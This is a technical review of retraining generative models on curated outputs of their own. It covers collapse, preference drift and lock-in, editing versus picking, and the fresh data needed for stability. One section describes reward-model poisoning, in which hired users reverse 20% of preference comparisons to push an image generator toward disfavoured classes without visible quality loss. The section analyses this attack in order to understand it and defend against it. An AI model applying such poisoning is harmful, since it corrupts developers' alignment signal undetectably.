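A loop without fresh or reference data still collapses under the random variation in reward that Zhao and colleagues study, because the reward varies independently for each candidate in a single pick, as if a watercolour fan judged the first picture and a photograph fan judged the second. When the number of candidates per pick, K, is large, only the average weight of each output matters, so the loop behaves as if all curators shared a single reward.

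Suppose 51% of curators give watercolours a weight of 10 and photographs a weight of 1, while the other 49% do the reverse. If each pick reflects one curator's taste, watercolours settle at about 51% of the output. If the taste varies from candidate to candidate within a pick, the weights average 5.59 for watercolours and 5.41 for photographs. Starting from equal shares, watercolours exceed 99% of the output after about 140 rounds (own arithmetic).

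This averaging can also favour divisive outputs. If curators' rewards for an output follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its average weight is exp(σ²/2) times what it would be if they all agreed on the mean. In each round, an output with σ = 1 therefore gets 1.65 times the weight of an uncontroversial one with the same average reward (own arithmetic).

When people choose among pictures, it is more realistic to assume that each pick reflects one person's taste, since the same person looks at all the candidates. Zhao and colleagues' model better describes a system that collects a separate rating for each output from whoever sees it. The way a developer collects preferences can therefore affect whether disagreement preserves variety, even if the people and their tastes are the same.

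Both models also keep the distribution of tastes constant. Wei and colleagues instead let a shared preference move a fixed fraction of the way toward the model's average output each round. If two groups' tastes converged similarly, the gap that protects a minority would shrink. In the simplest case, a 30% minority's favourites start to die out when the gap falls below 0.85. A gap of 3 that shrank by 10% per round would fall below that level after twelve rounds (own arithmetic).

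## The case that curators are an unreliable guide

A loop that preserves a minority's taste can also preserve its mistakes, because the two-group formula applies equally to both. If 30% of curators like watercolours best, that is a good reason to keep generating them. But there is no such reason to keep generating six-fingered hands if 30% of curators pick those pictures because they overlook the extra fingers.

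The basic theory assumes a single fixed reward, so it leaves this problem out. Researchers have since studied loops in which some curators mislead the model, models learn from each other's outputs, or people come to like what the model shows them.

### Careless curators and misleading ones

Wei and Zhang suppose that a fraction m of the picks come from users whose reward differs from that of the genuine curators. Their example is a company that hires people to pick badly on a rival's platform, but the mathematics is the same for honest mistakes. Let w be the weight exp(r) that genuine curators give an output, and u the weight that the other users give it. For large K, the update formula implies that one round changes the average of w by

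(1 − m) × (variance of w) / (average of w) + m × (covariance of w and u) / (average of u).

Genuine picks supply the variance term, which is never negative. The covariance is positive if outputs that score high on one reward also tend to score high on the other. So if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs, the average still rises. (Wei and Zhang's own lower bound divides the covariance by the smallest value of u. This overstates the guaranteed gain when the covariance is positive, but the gain is still positive for large K.)

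Someone who picks at random gives every output the same weight, so the covariance is zero. If 20% of picks are random, each round brings 80% of the usual gain (own arithmetic). Careless curators therefore slow the loop down without changing where it ends. Curators do more harm only if they prefer what the others dislike, which they can do unintentionally. For example, an annotator who rewards confident answers does this if those answers are more often wrong.

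A negative correlation removes the guarantee, but the reward doesn't have to fall. In the earlier example, genuine curators are twice as likely to pick the preferred type as an ordinary output. Suppose misleading curators have exactly the opposite preference. With large K, the preferred type still takes over if they make less than a third of the picks, disappears if they make more than two thirds, and remains part of a mixture between those limits. If the preferred type starts at 10% and misleading curators make 20% of the picks, its share after ten rounds is 87%, compared with 99% when all curators are genuine (own arithmetic).

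A positive correlation may not last, either. Suppose a chatbot's answers are 10% accurate, 10% glib and 80% gibberish. Genuine curators give these types weights of 4, 2 and 1, while the 30% of curators who fall for glib answers give them weights of 1, 10 and 1. At first the two groups' weights are positively correlated, because both groups prefer glib answers to gibberish. Once the gibberish has gone, only accurate and glib answers remain, and the groups disagree about which are better. The loop ends with 48% accurate answers and an average genuine weight of 2.96, well short of the possible 4 (own arithmetic).

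### What misleading picks did to an image generator

Wei and Zhang tested this with their CIFAR-10 loop, which rewards aeroplanes most and trucks least. A reward model learned these preferences from pairwise comparisons and then selected the training images. They reversed 20% of the comparisons, either at random or in a way intended to do the most damage.

With the damaging reversals, the average reward fell steadily, and the model came to generate mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes that genuine curators liked least. Equal class shares give an average reward of 5.5. After one round, honest curation had raised the average to 6.36, but with the reversals it was between 5.47 and 5.65, depending on how the researchers chose the comparisons. The tampering had therefore cancelled almost all of the gain. The average reward also fell in a run on CIFAR-100. Image quality did not decline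 noticeably, so someone who checked only image quality could have missed the problem.

This is worse than the formula suggests. If two groups have strong and opposite tastes, a group that makes 20% of the picks should end up with roughly 20% of the output. The results probably differ because a single reward model did all the selecting, so the reversed comparisons could distort every pick. A developer who trains a reward model on users' choices may therefore be more vulnerable to users who choose misleadingly than one who trains directly on the outputs users pick.

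Random reversals did less harm. The average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the model still made a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars. The formula predicts only a slower rise, but the results varied widely between runs.

The researchers also mixed real CIFAR-10 photographs into the training data of the loop with damaging reversals. This moved the class proportions closer to those of the real photographs, but not toward the classes that genuine curators preferred, because the photographs contain information about how common each class is, not which classes people like. Fresh real data can reduce the damage from misleading picks, but a limited amount did not restore alignment with the curators.

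Another possible defence is to discard unusual picks, but Wei and Zhang warn that this could also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. Removing those preferences would undo the protection that honest disagreement can give to variety.

### When two models train on each other's outputs

Honest curators can also be a poor guide for training a model if they were judging another model's outputs for a different purpose. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies two models that each train on real data and on curated and uncurated outputs, some of which come from the other model. It measures each model's alignment as the average reward that the model's own users would give its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs.

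With enough real data in every round, the two models settle at an equilibrium. The paper analyzes how this equilibrium changes when one model trains on slightly more curated data. Self-influence is the effect on that model's own alignment, and cross-influence is the effect on the other model's alignment. When models interact, even self-influence can be negative, which means that training a model on more curated data can make it less aligned.

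Curated data can reflect the tastes of people other than a model's own users. If one model's users like warm colours and another's like cool ones, training the first model on the second group's favourites moves it away from what its own users like.

The models can also change each other in ways that reverse the effect of good picks. The paper's formula for self-influence is

[1 / (1 − h)] × g · (S × d).

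Here h is the curated share of the first model's data, d is the direction in which the curated data push that model's parameters, and g is the direction that would raise its alignment fastest. The dot is an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. The matrix S accounts for the model's sensitivity to the push and for all feedback through the other model, so S × d may not point in a helpful direction even if d does.

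For example, suppose one model writes captions for images, another makes images from captions, and each trains on the other's outputs. In every cycle, curation makes the captions one unit more accurate but one unit less detailed than they would otherwise be, and readers care only about accuracy. Half of any lost detail carries over to the next cycle, and each unit of detail already lost reduces the accuracy of the next captions by 0.8 units. Compared with no curation, accuracy is 1 unit higher after one cycle, 0.2 higher after two and 0.2 lower after three, and it eventually settles 0.6 units lower (own arithmetic). This happens even though the curators choose accurate captions every time, and a developer who stopped measuring after two cycles would conclude that curation was working.

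The paper gives a similar example with two traits, but with its numbers, retraining would move the two models away from the equilibrium, because a disturbance can grow by a factor of 1.64 each time it passes through both (own arithmetic). The reversal doesn't depend on this flaw, since it also occurs in the caption example, where disturbances shrink.

A simulation with Gaussian models also shows the reversal. Curated data made up 40% of the first model's training mix, and their direct effect was to help both models at every strength of interaction. Increasing the curated share improved both models when they interacted weakly, but when they interacted strongly, it improved the first and made the second worse.

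### Warm images, cool images and short texts

The paper's image experiment used two CIFAR-10 generators, one with a reward for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each round of training used 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, which raised its curated share to 60%. They did this in six settings that differed in how much of each model's synthetic data came from the other.

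The extra curation improved the warm model's alignment when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting where that share was higher. Extra curation for the warm model also tended to reduce the cool model's alignment when all of the cool model's synthetic data came from the warm model. When both models depended heavily on each other, their rewards stayed low and the extra data made little difference.

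The decline in the warm model is not very surprising, because the extra curated images included some chosen for their cool colours. It mainly shows that training on the wrong users' data can shift a model toward their tastes. Adding curated images also cut the warm model's share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the comparison changed two things at once. The Gaussian simulation is better evidence that interaction can reverse the effect of helpful picks.

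A test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, revealed a different problem. One copy summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, but each trained only on data from the other. Their scores hardly changed on their own tasks but improved when they received the other task's inputs, so training had changed the models in ways that the usual tests didn't detect.

### Larger networks of models

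People with different tastes might preserve variety by using different models. This protection weakens if the models train on each other's outputs, even without people selecting those outputs. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks in which each model trains on its own real data and a weighted mix of the network's outputs.

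Suppose every model fits its training data perfectly and draws its synthetic data equally from all the models. If a fraction f of each model's training data is real, its average output is f times the average of its own real data plus (1 − f) times the network's average. The variance between the models' average outputs is then f² times what it would be if each trained on its real data alone, which is 25% for f = 0.5 and 4% for f = 0.2 (own arithmetic from the paper's formula).

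How much variance survives also depends on which models exchange data. If f = 0.5 and four models form two pairs that take only 5% of their synthetic data from each other, about 83% of the variance between the pairs would survive. If each model took equal amounts from itself and its partner, only a quarter of the variance within each pair would survive (own arithmetic). Groups of models can therefore stay different as long as little data passes between them.

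An experiment with four image generators gave broadly similar results. Each generator's real data covered a different set of CIFAR-10 classes, with one covering all ten. When the generators trained on each other's outputs, a larger share of synthetic data generally made them more alike, and stronger connections between them sped this up. Generators that trained in isolation did not become more alike, but much of the difference between them came from training errors, so greater difference between models isn't necessarily useful variety.

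The networks can also become unstable. Each model may amplify or dampen a disturbance that reaches it through other models' outputs. The paper's sufficient condition for stability can hold only if the amplification factors around every closed chain of models multiply to less than 1. A chain with factors of 2, 0.7 and 0.6 passes this test, since their product is 0.84 (own arithmetic). A model that amplifies disturbances may be harmless if the other models in the chain dampen them. A developer that checks only its own model can't tell whether the chain is stable.

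### When the model changes its curators' tastes

All of these results assume that people know what they like before the model shows them anything. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption in their paper on co-evolving preferences. They represent an output by a list of features, such as how much it looks like an aeroplane or a cat, and the curators' shared taste by a list of the same length. The reward is higher the better the two lists match. After each round, taste changes according to

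new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × (average features of the new model's outputs).

The number β sets how quickly people adapt. A second number, τ, sets how strongly their taste affects their picks.

A model might produce 55% of one kind of output and 45% of another, where the two kinds have no features in common and curators start out liking both equally. If the curators' taste stays fixed, their selection leaves those shares unchanged. If their taste drifts, with β = 0.1, τ = 5 and large K, the first kind's lead reinforces itself, and its share is 70% after five rounds and 99% after nine (own arithmetic). The other kind would have become dominant if it had started with 55%.

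Drift can reverse the result of a real preference. Suppose curators initially pick kind A 1.65 times as often as kind B, but A makes up only 10% of the output. The table shows A's share, calculated for this report with the same β, τ and K.

| Round | Fixed taste | Drifting taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% |
| 6 | 69% | 1% |
| 10 | 94% | 0% |

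The loop gives people A, the output they originally wanted, if their taste stays fixed. But if their taste drifts, they get used to B before A becomes common, and A disappears. They now prefer B, so in a survey they would say they were satisfied. Whether the loop has failed depends on whether their original or later taste should count, and the reward can't be used to decide that.

### How far lock-in has support

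Wei and colleagues prove that, without fresh data, any output can have an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and people's taste matches it exactly. The exact rule for how people's taste drifts matters little, as long as their taste stops changing once the outputs match it.

Their theorem about reaching such an equilibrium covers a narrower case than the phrase "initial advantage" suggests. If the outputs have no features in common, it applies only when one output already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model generates and taste is already close to that output. With two candidates per pick and τ = 5, the other outputs together must make up less than about 0.004% (own arithmetic). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the 55% example shows that lock-in can happen from a much weaker starting position. The theorem doesn't establish which output wins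 in such cases.

In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 image generator received no fresh data. In each round, it generated 10,000 images and trained on 5,000 selected from them. When the starting taste was entirely for aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while every other class fell below 5%. When the starting taste was entirely for cats, the model moved toward cats instead.

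These two runs show that the starting taste matters, but they barely test whether that taste drifts. With β = 0.01, at least 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds (own arithmetic). A fixed taste for aeroplanes or cats would have led to the same two results. The model also started with roughly equal shares of all classes, so neither class had an early advantage in the outputs. The experiment therefore didn't test the case in the table, where a common output overcomes people's original preference.

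When the researchers raised β to 0.3, lock-in slowed. People first adapted to the model's mixed output, which weakened their taste for aeroplanes. As aeroplanes became more common, that taste recovered and the model's output narrowed again. Faster adaptation can delay lock-in when the model's output starts out varied.

The theory describes the direction of these runs better than their speed. With a weaker preference (τ = 1 instead of 5), the class proportions stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, although the exact large-K formula predicts that aeroplanes would pass 90% in about five (own arithmetic). Even with τ = 5, the real model took many rounds to make a change that the formula predicts would be nearly complete after one.

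Other models behaved similarly. With a different image generator, aeroplanes reached 58% to 59% after ten rounds in three runs, and the images became blurrier. GPT-2, trained on news with a starting taste for sport, produced more than 90% sports articles by round ten. Its class proportions fluctuated and were uneven even when it trained only on balanced human-written news. In the main image experiment, a large enough share of fresh data prevented lock-in from either starting taste.

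### What has evidence from people

No person chose the training data in any of these experiments. Classifiers, colour formulas and task scores stood in for curators, and the network experiments had no curation. Misleading curation, backfiring between models and lock-in are therefore results from theory and simulation. They show what would happen if people behaved as assumed.

There is at least some evidence about the human side of drifting taste. Wei and colleagues describe Jakesch and colleagues' *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) as showing that biased writing assistants shift people's later opinions on the topic. They also cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) as finding that help from language models changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing, and Doshi and Hauser (2024) as finding that AI assistance makes what people produce less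 diverse.

These findings make it plausible that a model can influence the people who judge it. But the drift model assumes a more specific effect, that people who see more of one kind of output become more likely to pick it. Changes in people's political opinions or writing style don't establish that. Lock-in also requires the effect to last from one round of training to the next and to outweigh what people already like.

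A system can also lose track of people's preferences when those preferences stay the same. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies repeated training against a learned reward model. As Wei and colleagues describe it, optimising the generative model can corrupt the reward model's estimate of a fixed human preference, and the paper proposes a change to the training method that accounts for this influence. Asking people again could reveal this error. If their tastes had drifted instead, their new answers would agree with the model, and a developer would need a record of their preferences from before they started using it.

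## Does editing affect the loop differently from picking?

Most theory about curated loops covers people who choose among outputs without changing them. Wei and colleagues, for example, list editing as a form of curation, but their equations describe only selection. Editing differs in principle because it can add something to the training data that the model would never have generated. How much this matters in practice depends on how much people change each draft and whether their changes are all in the same direction.

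### How editing adds new content

Picking only rescales the probabilities of outputs that the model already generates. For editing, write E(y | x) for the probability that an editor turns draft x into y. If the next model fits the edited outputs perfectly, then

pₜ₊₁(y) = sum over all drafts x of pₜ(x) × E(y | x).

An output y can now appear even if pₜ(y) is zero, as long as editors sometimes turn another draft into it.

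Editing can also make the loop's long-run output independent of the first model. Suppose that in every round editors turn 1% of a chatbot's formal answers into informal ones and 3% of its informal answers into formal ones. Formal answers settle at 75% of the output, even if the first model produced none (own arithmetic). Picking can't remove the first model's influence without fresh data.

Picking and editing can reinforce each other. Suppose a chatbot initially never includes a worked example in its answers, and each round editors add a worked example to 1% of the answers that lack one. With editing alone, about 10% of answers have a worked example after ten rounds. If curators also choose from many candidates and are twice as likely to pick an answer that has a worked example, the share passes one half in the seventh round and reaches 92% in the tenth (own arithmetic).

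### A correction step between rounds

The closest theory to this comes from Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*. In their loop, a corrector changes each synthetic output before the next model trains on it. They define a correction of strength γ as

corrected distribution = (model + γ × ideal model) / (1 + γ),

where the ideal model is the best that the chosen kind of network could achieve. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and at γ = 1 half of the corrected data comes from the ideal model. The same formula describes someone who throws away a share γ/(1 + γ) of the drafts and replaces each with a sample from the ideal model. Gillman and colleagues point out that adding fresh human data is a special case. The corrector in this theory already knows the right answer, so the theorem concerns how much such knowledge stabilises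 the loop.

It applies when the first model is already close to the ideal one and

λ × (1 + εL/α) < (1 + γ) / (2 + γ).

Here λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, so f = 1/(1 + λ), and ε is the distance between the ideal model and the real data. The constant α measures how sharply the training objective peaks at the ideal model, and L measures how much the objective's curvature varies from one example to another. If the condition holds, the initial error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from a remainder due to finite data and imperfect optimisation. The right-hand side is 1/2 without correction and approaches 1 as γ grows, so even a perfect corrector only doubles the amount of synthetic data that the theorem allows.

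That limit probably comes from the method of proof. With a perfect corrector, the synthetic data are as good as the ideal model's own outputs, so there is no obvious reason to limit their use. If the network can represent the real data exactly, a formula in the proof implies that a small initial error is multiplied by (1 − f)/(1 + γ) each round, which is below 1 for any positive f (own derivation). With f = 0.2 and unlimited data, about 11% of the error remains after ten rounds without correction, compared with about 1% if γ = 0.25 (own arithmetic).

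Gillman and colleagues conclude that any amount of correction gives a better model. But their proof compares upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every case.

### Corrected digits and corrected movements

Their first image experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST. The corrector replaced every synthetic digit with the nearest of 16 typical images of that digit, computed from the real data. After 50 rounds with one and a half times as much synthetic as real data, the uncorrected loop generated many illegible digits, while the corrected one stayed legible. This corrector reduces all the synthetic data to at most 160 different images (own arithmetic), so the real digits in every round had to supply the rest of the variety.

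The main experiment used a model that turns a written description, such as "get down on all fours and crawl across the floor", into a sequence of skeleton poses. Such models often generate impossible movements, such as a foot sinking through the floor. The corrector was a program that controlled a humanoid figure in a physics simulator. The program made the figure imitate each generated movement as closely as physics allowed, and the imitation replaced the original in the training data.

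The researchers ran 50 rounds in three versions: training on real movements only, on real and uncorrected synthetic movements, and on real and corrected synthetic movements. With only 64 real movements and as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected loop collapsed. Its FID score diverged, and its movements stopped becoming better matches for the descriptions. The corrected loop didn't collapse, and its scores ended close to those of the model trained only on real movements. In another run with 64 real movements but only a quarter as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected model generated a figure that moved toward the camera for no reason, put a leg through the floor and seemed to crawl, although the description was only of a standing stretch. The corrected model's version had none of these faults. With 2,794 real movements and a quarter as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected loop did better, but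 its FID was still worse on average and less steady.

This is good evidence that changing outputs between rounds can prevent collapse. But correction mostly just made the synthetic data harmless, since the model trained without synthetic data did about as well. Real data also made up at least half of the mix in every motion run, so these runs don't test whether correction could sustain a loop with little or no fresh data.

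### When a model edits human text

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) have a language model change some of a human text, rather than having people edit the model's output. They had found that fully synthetic text lacks the long tail of unusual passages in human writing, and that selecting synthetic text to resemble human text didn't solve the problem. Editing human text keeps most of that tail.

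Their method, token-level editing, uses Llama 3 8B to compute the probability of each token in a human text given the tokens before it. Wherever that probability is at least 99%, the model resamples the token from its eight most likely candidates. In the researchers' biomedical data, 27% of tokens had a probability above 90%, so at most 27% could qualify for resampling. If the draw follows the model's own probabilities, it returns the original token at least 99% of the time, so fewer than 0.3% of tokens would change (own arithmetic).

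The theory behind the method uses linear regression with T data points, d inputs and noise of variance σ². When each model trains on its predecessor's predictions, the test error after n rounds is n × σ²d/(T − d − 1), which grows without limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that with editing the error never exceeds 2σ²d/(T − d − 1). With 1,000 data points and 100 inputs, the error after ten rounds would be 1.11σ² without editing, while the limit with editing is 0.22σ² (own arithmetic).

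This limit can't hold for every kind of editing, because the protection against collapse comes from the human data that the model leaves unchanged. If the model replaced every data point in every round, the procedure would be identical to the loop that collapses. A second version of the theorem assumes that the amount of editing shrinks by a constant factor each round.

The language-model experiments each edited a dataset once and trained on the result, so they were not loops. After further training on biomedical text, OLMo-1B, a small open model, averaged 40.9 on biomedical tasks when the text was edited and 38.8 when it was not. Llama 3 8B averaged 56.5 with edited text and 56.0 with unedited text. Because so few tokens were changed, some of these gains may be ordinary variation between training runs.

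In both papers, a program made the changes. Gillman and colleagues mention manual correction but dismiss it as impractical for datasets as large as those developers use. There seems to be no published experiment that repeatedly retrains a model on people's edits of its own drafts. *Revision Matters* (2024) comes close, but its human edits guide a design generator while it works, without retraining it. One human revision improved the generator's FID from 23.2 to 17.1. The generator then revised its own work twice more, and FID worsened to 18.3. The human edit added something the generator couldn't supply itself, but it didn't lead to further progress.

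### How much variety survives repeated editing

A simple model can fill part of this gap. All the figures in this part are this report's own arithmetic. Suppose each output is a number, such as the length of an answer, and each editor would have written a version of their own. That version is independent of the draft and varies between editors as much as ordinary human work does. The editor moves the draft a fraction a of the way toward it:

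edited output = (1 − a) × draft + a × editor's own version.

If Vₜ is the model's variance as a share of human variance, and each model fits the edited outputs perfectly, then

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)² × Vₜ + a².

The variance settles at a/(2 − a), which is 11% for a = 0.2 and 33% for a = 0.5. It doesn't fall to zero because editors keep adding variety. It still falls a long way because each round blends two independent versions, and the result lies between them.

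The result is worse if all editors move drafts toward the same house style, because nobody adds variety. Each round then multiplies the variance by (1 − a)², or 0.64 for a = 0.2. The table compares these cases with the earlier Gaussian example of picking, where the curators' tolerance equals the starting variance. The first model has the full human variance in every column.

| Round | Independent edits, a = 0.2 | Independent edits, a = 0.5 | House style, a = 0.2 | Picking |
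|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 34% | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 12% | 33% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 30 | 11% | 33% | 0.0002% | 3% |

Real editors probably fall between the two extremes. The final variance is a/(2 − a) times the variance among the editors' own versions. If a style guide removes half of that variance, the final variance for a = 0.2 drops from 11% to 5.6%. If curators first pick as in the table and then edit independently with a = 0.2, the variance settles at about 10% instead of falling to zero, as it does with picking alone.

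A 10% share of fresh data raises the final variance for a = 0.2 from 11% to about 32%. With the same share, the final variance would be 54% for a = 0.05 and 42% for a = 0.5, so moderate editing reduces variety more than very light or heavy editing. This is because very light edits barely blend anything, while heavy edits bring in plenty of the editor's own work.

These results depend on editors blending their version with the draft. If they instead leave 80% of drafts alone and replace the other 20% with their own versions, the variance stays at 100%, and any difference between the model and human work shrinks by a fifth each round. This is the correction that Gillman and colleagues study, with γ = 0.25 and human work as the ideal. Their definition therefore excludes the loss of variety that blending causes.

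Text editing combines replacement with partial adjustment. An editor who corrects a date replaces one fact and leaves the others alone, while one who makes a stiff answer somewhat friendlier adjusts its tone only partly. The replacement also isn't fully independent of the model's draft, since the editor has just read it.

### How far people depart from a draft

The best evidence on edit strength comes from translation, because professional translators have long corrected machine output, a practice called post-editing. Researchers measure the effort with HTER, the number of word-level edits that separate the machine's draft from the corrected version, divided by the length of the text.

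*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports an average HTER of 8.0, or about eight edits per hundred words, for translators working on specialised texts. Experts in language technology who corrected the same kind of output had an HTER more than ten points higher. The paper suggests that the translators followed established post-editing guidelines, so how much people change depends partly on what they think the job is.

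HTER isn't the same quantity as a, since one changed word can reverse a sentence's meaning. But if a were about 0.08, the variance after ten rounds would be 22% of its starting value with independent edits and 19% with a house style (own arithmetic). With editing this light, agreement among editors makes little difference over ten rounds, far less than whether they blend or replace.

The amount of editing also varies a lot from sentence to sentence. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a machine draft. For one sentence recommending inland waterways as a holiday theme, the Dutch post-editor changed only the last word of the draft, while the Vietnamese post-editor rewrote most of it. Post-editing was consistently faster than translating from scratch, but the time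 saved differed widely between languages and translation systems.

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared the lexical variety of raw machine translations, post-edited machine translations and human translations from scratch, using six combinations of dataset and language pair. Lexical variety was measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Post-edited text fell between the other two every time. Editors closed between 30% and 81% of the gap between machine and human translation (calculated here from the paper's figures).

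These percentages are rough because the translation systems are old and each dataset has a flaw. In one, the post-editors were professionals, but the people who translated from scratch were not necessarily. In another, the human translators worked from Czech, while the machines translated from a different language. In the third, the raw machine text and the drafts that the post-editors corrected came from different systems. Post-editing also didn't restore everything. In three of the six comparisons, the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) was further from human translation in the post-edited text than in the raw machine output.

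In a loop, the long-run loss of lexical variety would depend heavily on how much editors restore. Suppose each retraining removes an amount g of variety, and editors then restore a share c of everything missing so far. The shortfall after editing settles at g × (1 − c)/c, which is 2.3g if editors restore 30% and about 0.2g if they restore 81% (own arithmetic). In both cases the decline stops, whereas it would continue without editing.

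Literary translation shows a similar partial recovery. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found that post-editing brought machine translations closer to human ones in how often and how strongly they expressed emotion, though human translations still scored higher. Results differed between systems, and the paper suggests that GPT-3.5's weaker drafts may have prompted more substantial revisions, which restored emotional high points better than edits to GPT-4's drafts did. If so, editors may change less as a model improves and its drafts become more convincing, and the loop would then receive less new content.

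### Whether editors pull in the same direction

People who correct text seem to make many kinds of changes. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) examined corrections to machine translations into Sinhala. In literature, editors changed the level of formality, replaced loanwords and reordered sentences, and no one type of edit dominated. About half of the literary edits were purely stylistic. In news, most edits fixed punctuation and spelling. This is only weak evidence of independence, because many kinds of edits can still move text toward a single style.

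*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) measured whether edits made a translation more or less literal. When a person revised human drafts, the edits leaned moderately toward less literal text, with 44% making it less literal, 29% making it more literal, and 27% making little difference. Language models given the same task edited far more often.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between human and machine editing. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, then compared the students' revisions with the models' using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a point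 in space.

The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and all in roughly the same direction. This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal changes or only grammar corrections. The models also changed the essays' vocabulary more, and GPT-5 mini changed it nearly three times as much as the students did.

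The students' revisions resemble independent edits, while the models' resemble a house style. But the students were revising their own essays, which already differed from one another, whereas someone correcting a chatbot's draft starts from text with much less individual character.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to that situation, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they wished. About half of the 55 took little or none of their text from it, and their essays were as varied as those of people who had no chatbot. The essays of heavy users formed a tight cluster in a region that contained no essays from the group without a chatbot. Any changes the heavy users made to the chatbot's text did not restore the variety of unaided writing. They were about as satisfied with their essays as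 the other participants, even though they found them less creative and less like their own voice.

The models' shared direction also matters when annotators use a language model to edit. Annotators who ask a chatbot to tidy up their corrections may all push them the same way. The training data would then drift toward one style even though many people had edited it.

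## How much fresh human data does a curated loop need?

Text that people write without a model's draft doesn't inherit the model's style, so adding some in every round limits how far the loop can drift. Depending on which published theorem is used, a loop is stable with a fresh share f above 67%, 75% or 99.7%, or just above zero. Much of the difference comes from how the theorems define "stable".

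"Stable" can mean that the loop reaches the same equilibrium whichever model it starts from. This makes the loop predictable but not necessarily good, since a loop that always ends up generating only aeroplanes is stable in this sense. "Stable" can also mean that the model stays close to the fresh data, or merely that rare content survives. With 10% fresh data, every subject that people write about stays in the output, but a type of output that curators prefer two to one can still grow from 10% of the total to 80%.

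Except where noted, the results below assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, as the basic theory of picking does.

### Loops without curation

Without curation, the different meanings of "stable" largely coincide. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove that the best model a given kind of network could learn from unlimited real data is an equilibrium, whatever the mix of real and synthetic data. Retraining it on a blend of real data and its own outputs gives the same model back. But if a model starts slightly off, training on its own outputs can magnify the error instead of correcting it.

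Their main theorem rules this out if

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Gillman and colleagues later relaxed this condition by adding a correction step. The symbols mean the same in both conditions, so λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data. The bracket is never below 1, so λ must be below 1/2, which means that less than one third of the data can be synthetic and more than two thirds must be fresh.

The theorem allows for an imperfect kind of network, but it assumes unlimited data and a first model already close to the best one. A second theorem covers finite samples and shows that, with high probability, the model stays near the best one but may not reach it.

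Bertrand and colleagues also tested a loop that exceeded the one-third limit on synthetic data. They repeatedly retrained a generator of face images on half real and half synthetic pictures, and its quality stayed similar to that of a generator retrained only on real pictures. A generator retrained only on its own outputs got visibly worse. The half-real loop therefore needed less than two thirds fresh data.

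Ferbach and colleagues explain why in their Theorem 2.2, which keeps the assumptions but bounds the error more tightly. Write c for Lε/α, which is small when the best model fits the real data well. The theorem requires c < 1 and λ < 1/(2c), which is the same as

f > 2c / (1 + 2c).

The required fresh share is 50% for c = 0.5, 17% for c = 0.1 and 2% for c = 0.01 (own arithmetic). If the network can represent the data exactly, c is zero and any positive share is enough. To calculate the share for a real system, a developer would need estimates of L, ε and α, which are hard to get for a large neural network.

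Close to the threshold, the loop corrects itself slowly. By the theorem's formula, each round multiplies the error in the model's parameters by at most about

λ(1 + c) / (1 + λ(1 − c)).

For c = 0.1, 20% fresh data is just enough, but up to 64% of the initial error can remain after ten rounds. With 50% fresh data, less than 1% remains (my calculation).

A small share of fresh data also limits the damage from sampling error, which Theorem 2.2 leaves out. The biased coin from the first section has a 20% chance of heads and is tossed 100 times per round. Without fresh data, the loop ends at all heads or none. If each toss has a 10% chance of coming from the original coin, the share of heads fluctuates around 20% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 tosses per round, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points (own arithmetic). A round can still produce no heads,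 but fresh tosses bring them back.

### Where picking and fresh data balance

Picking pulls the meanings of "stable" apart, because the fresh data stop being an equilibrium. The update is now

pₜ₊₁(x) = f × p_fresh(x) + (1 − f) × pₜ(x) × H(x),

where H(x) is still the factor by which picking multiplies the share of output x.

In the two-type example, the preferred type makes up 10% of the fresh data, and curators are twice as likely to pick it as an ordinary output in the same set. With large K, its share s settles where

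s = 0.1 × f + (1 − f) × 2s/(1 + s).

The table gives the final share of the preferred type for several fresh shares and choice set sizes (own arithmetic).

| Fresh share | K = 2 | K = 4 | Large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| 10% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| 1% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

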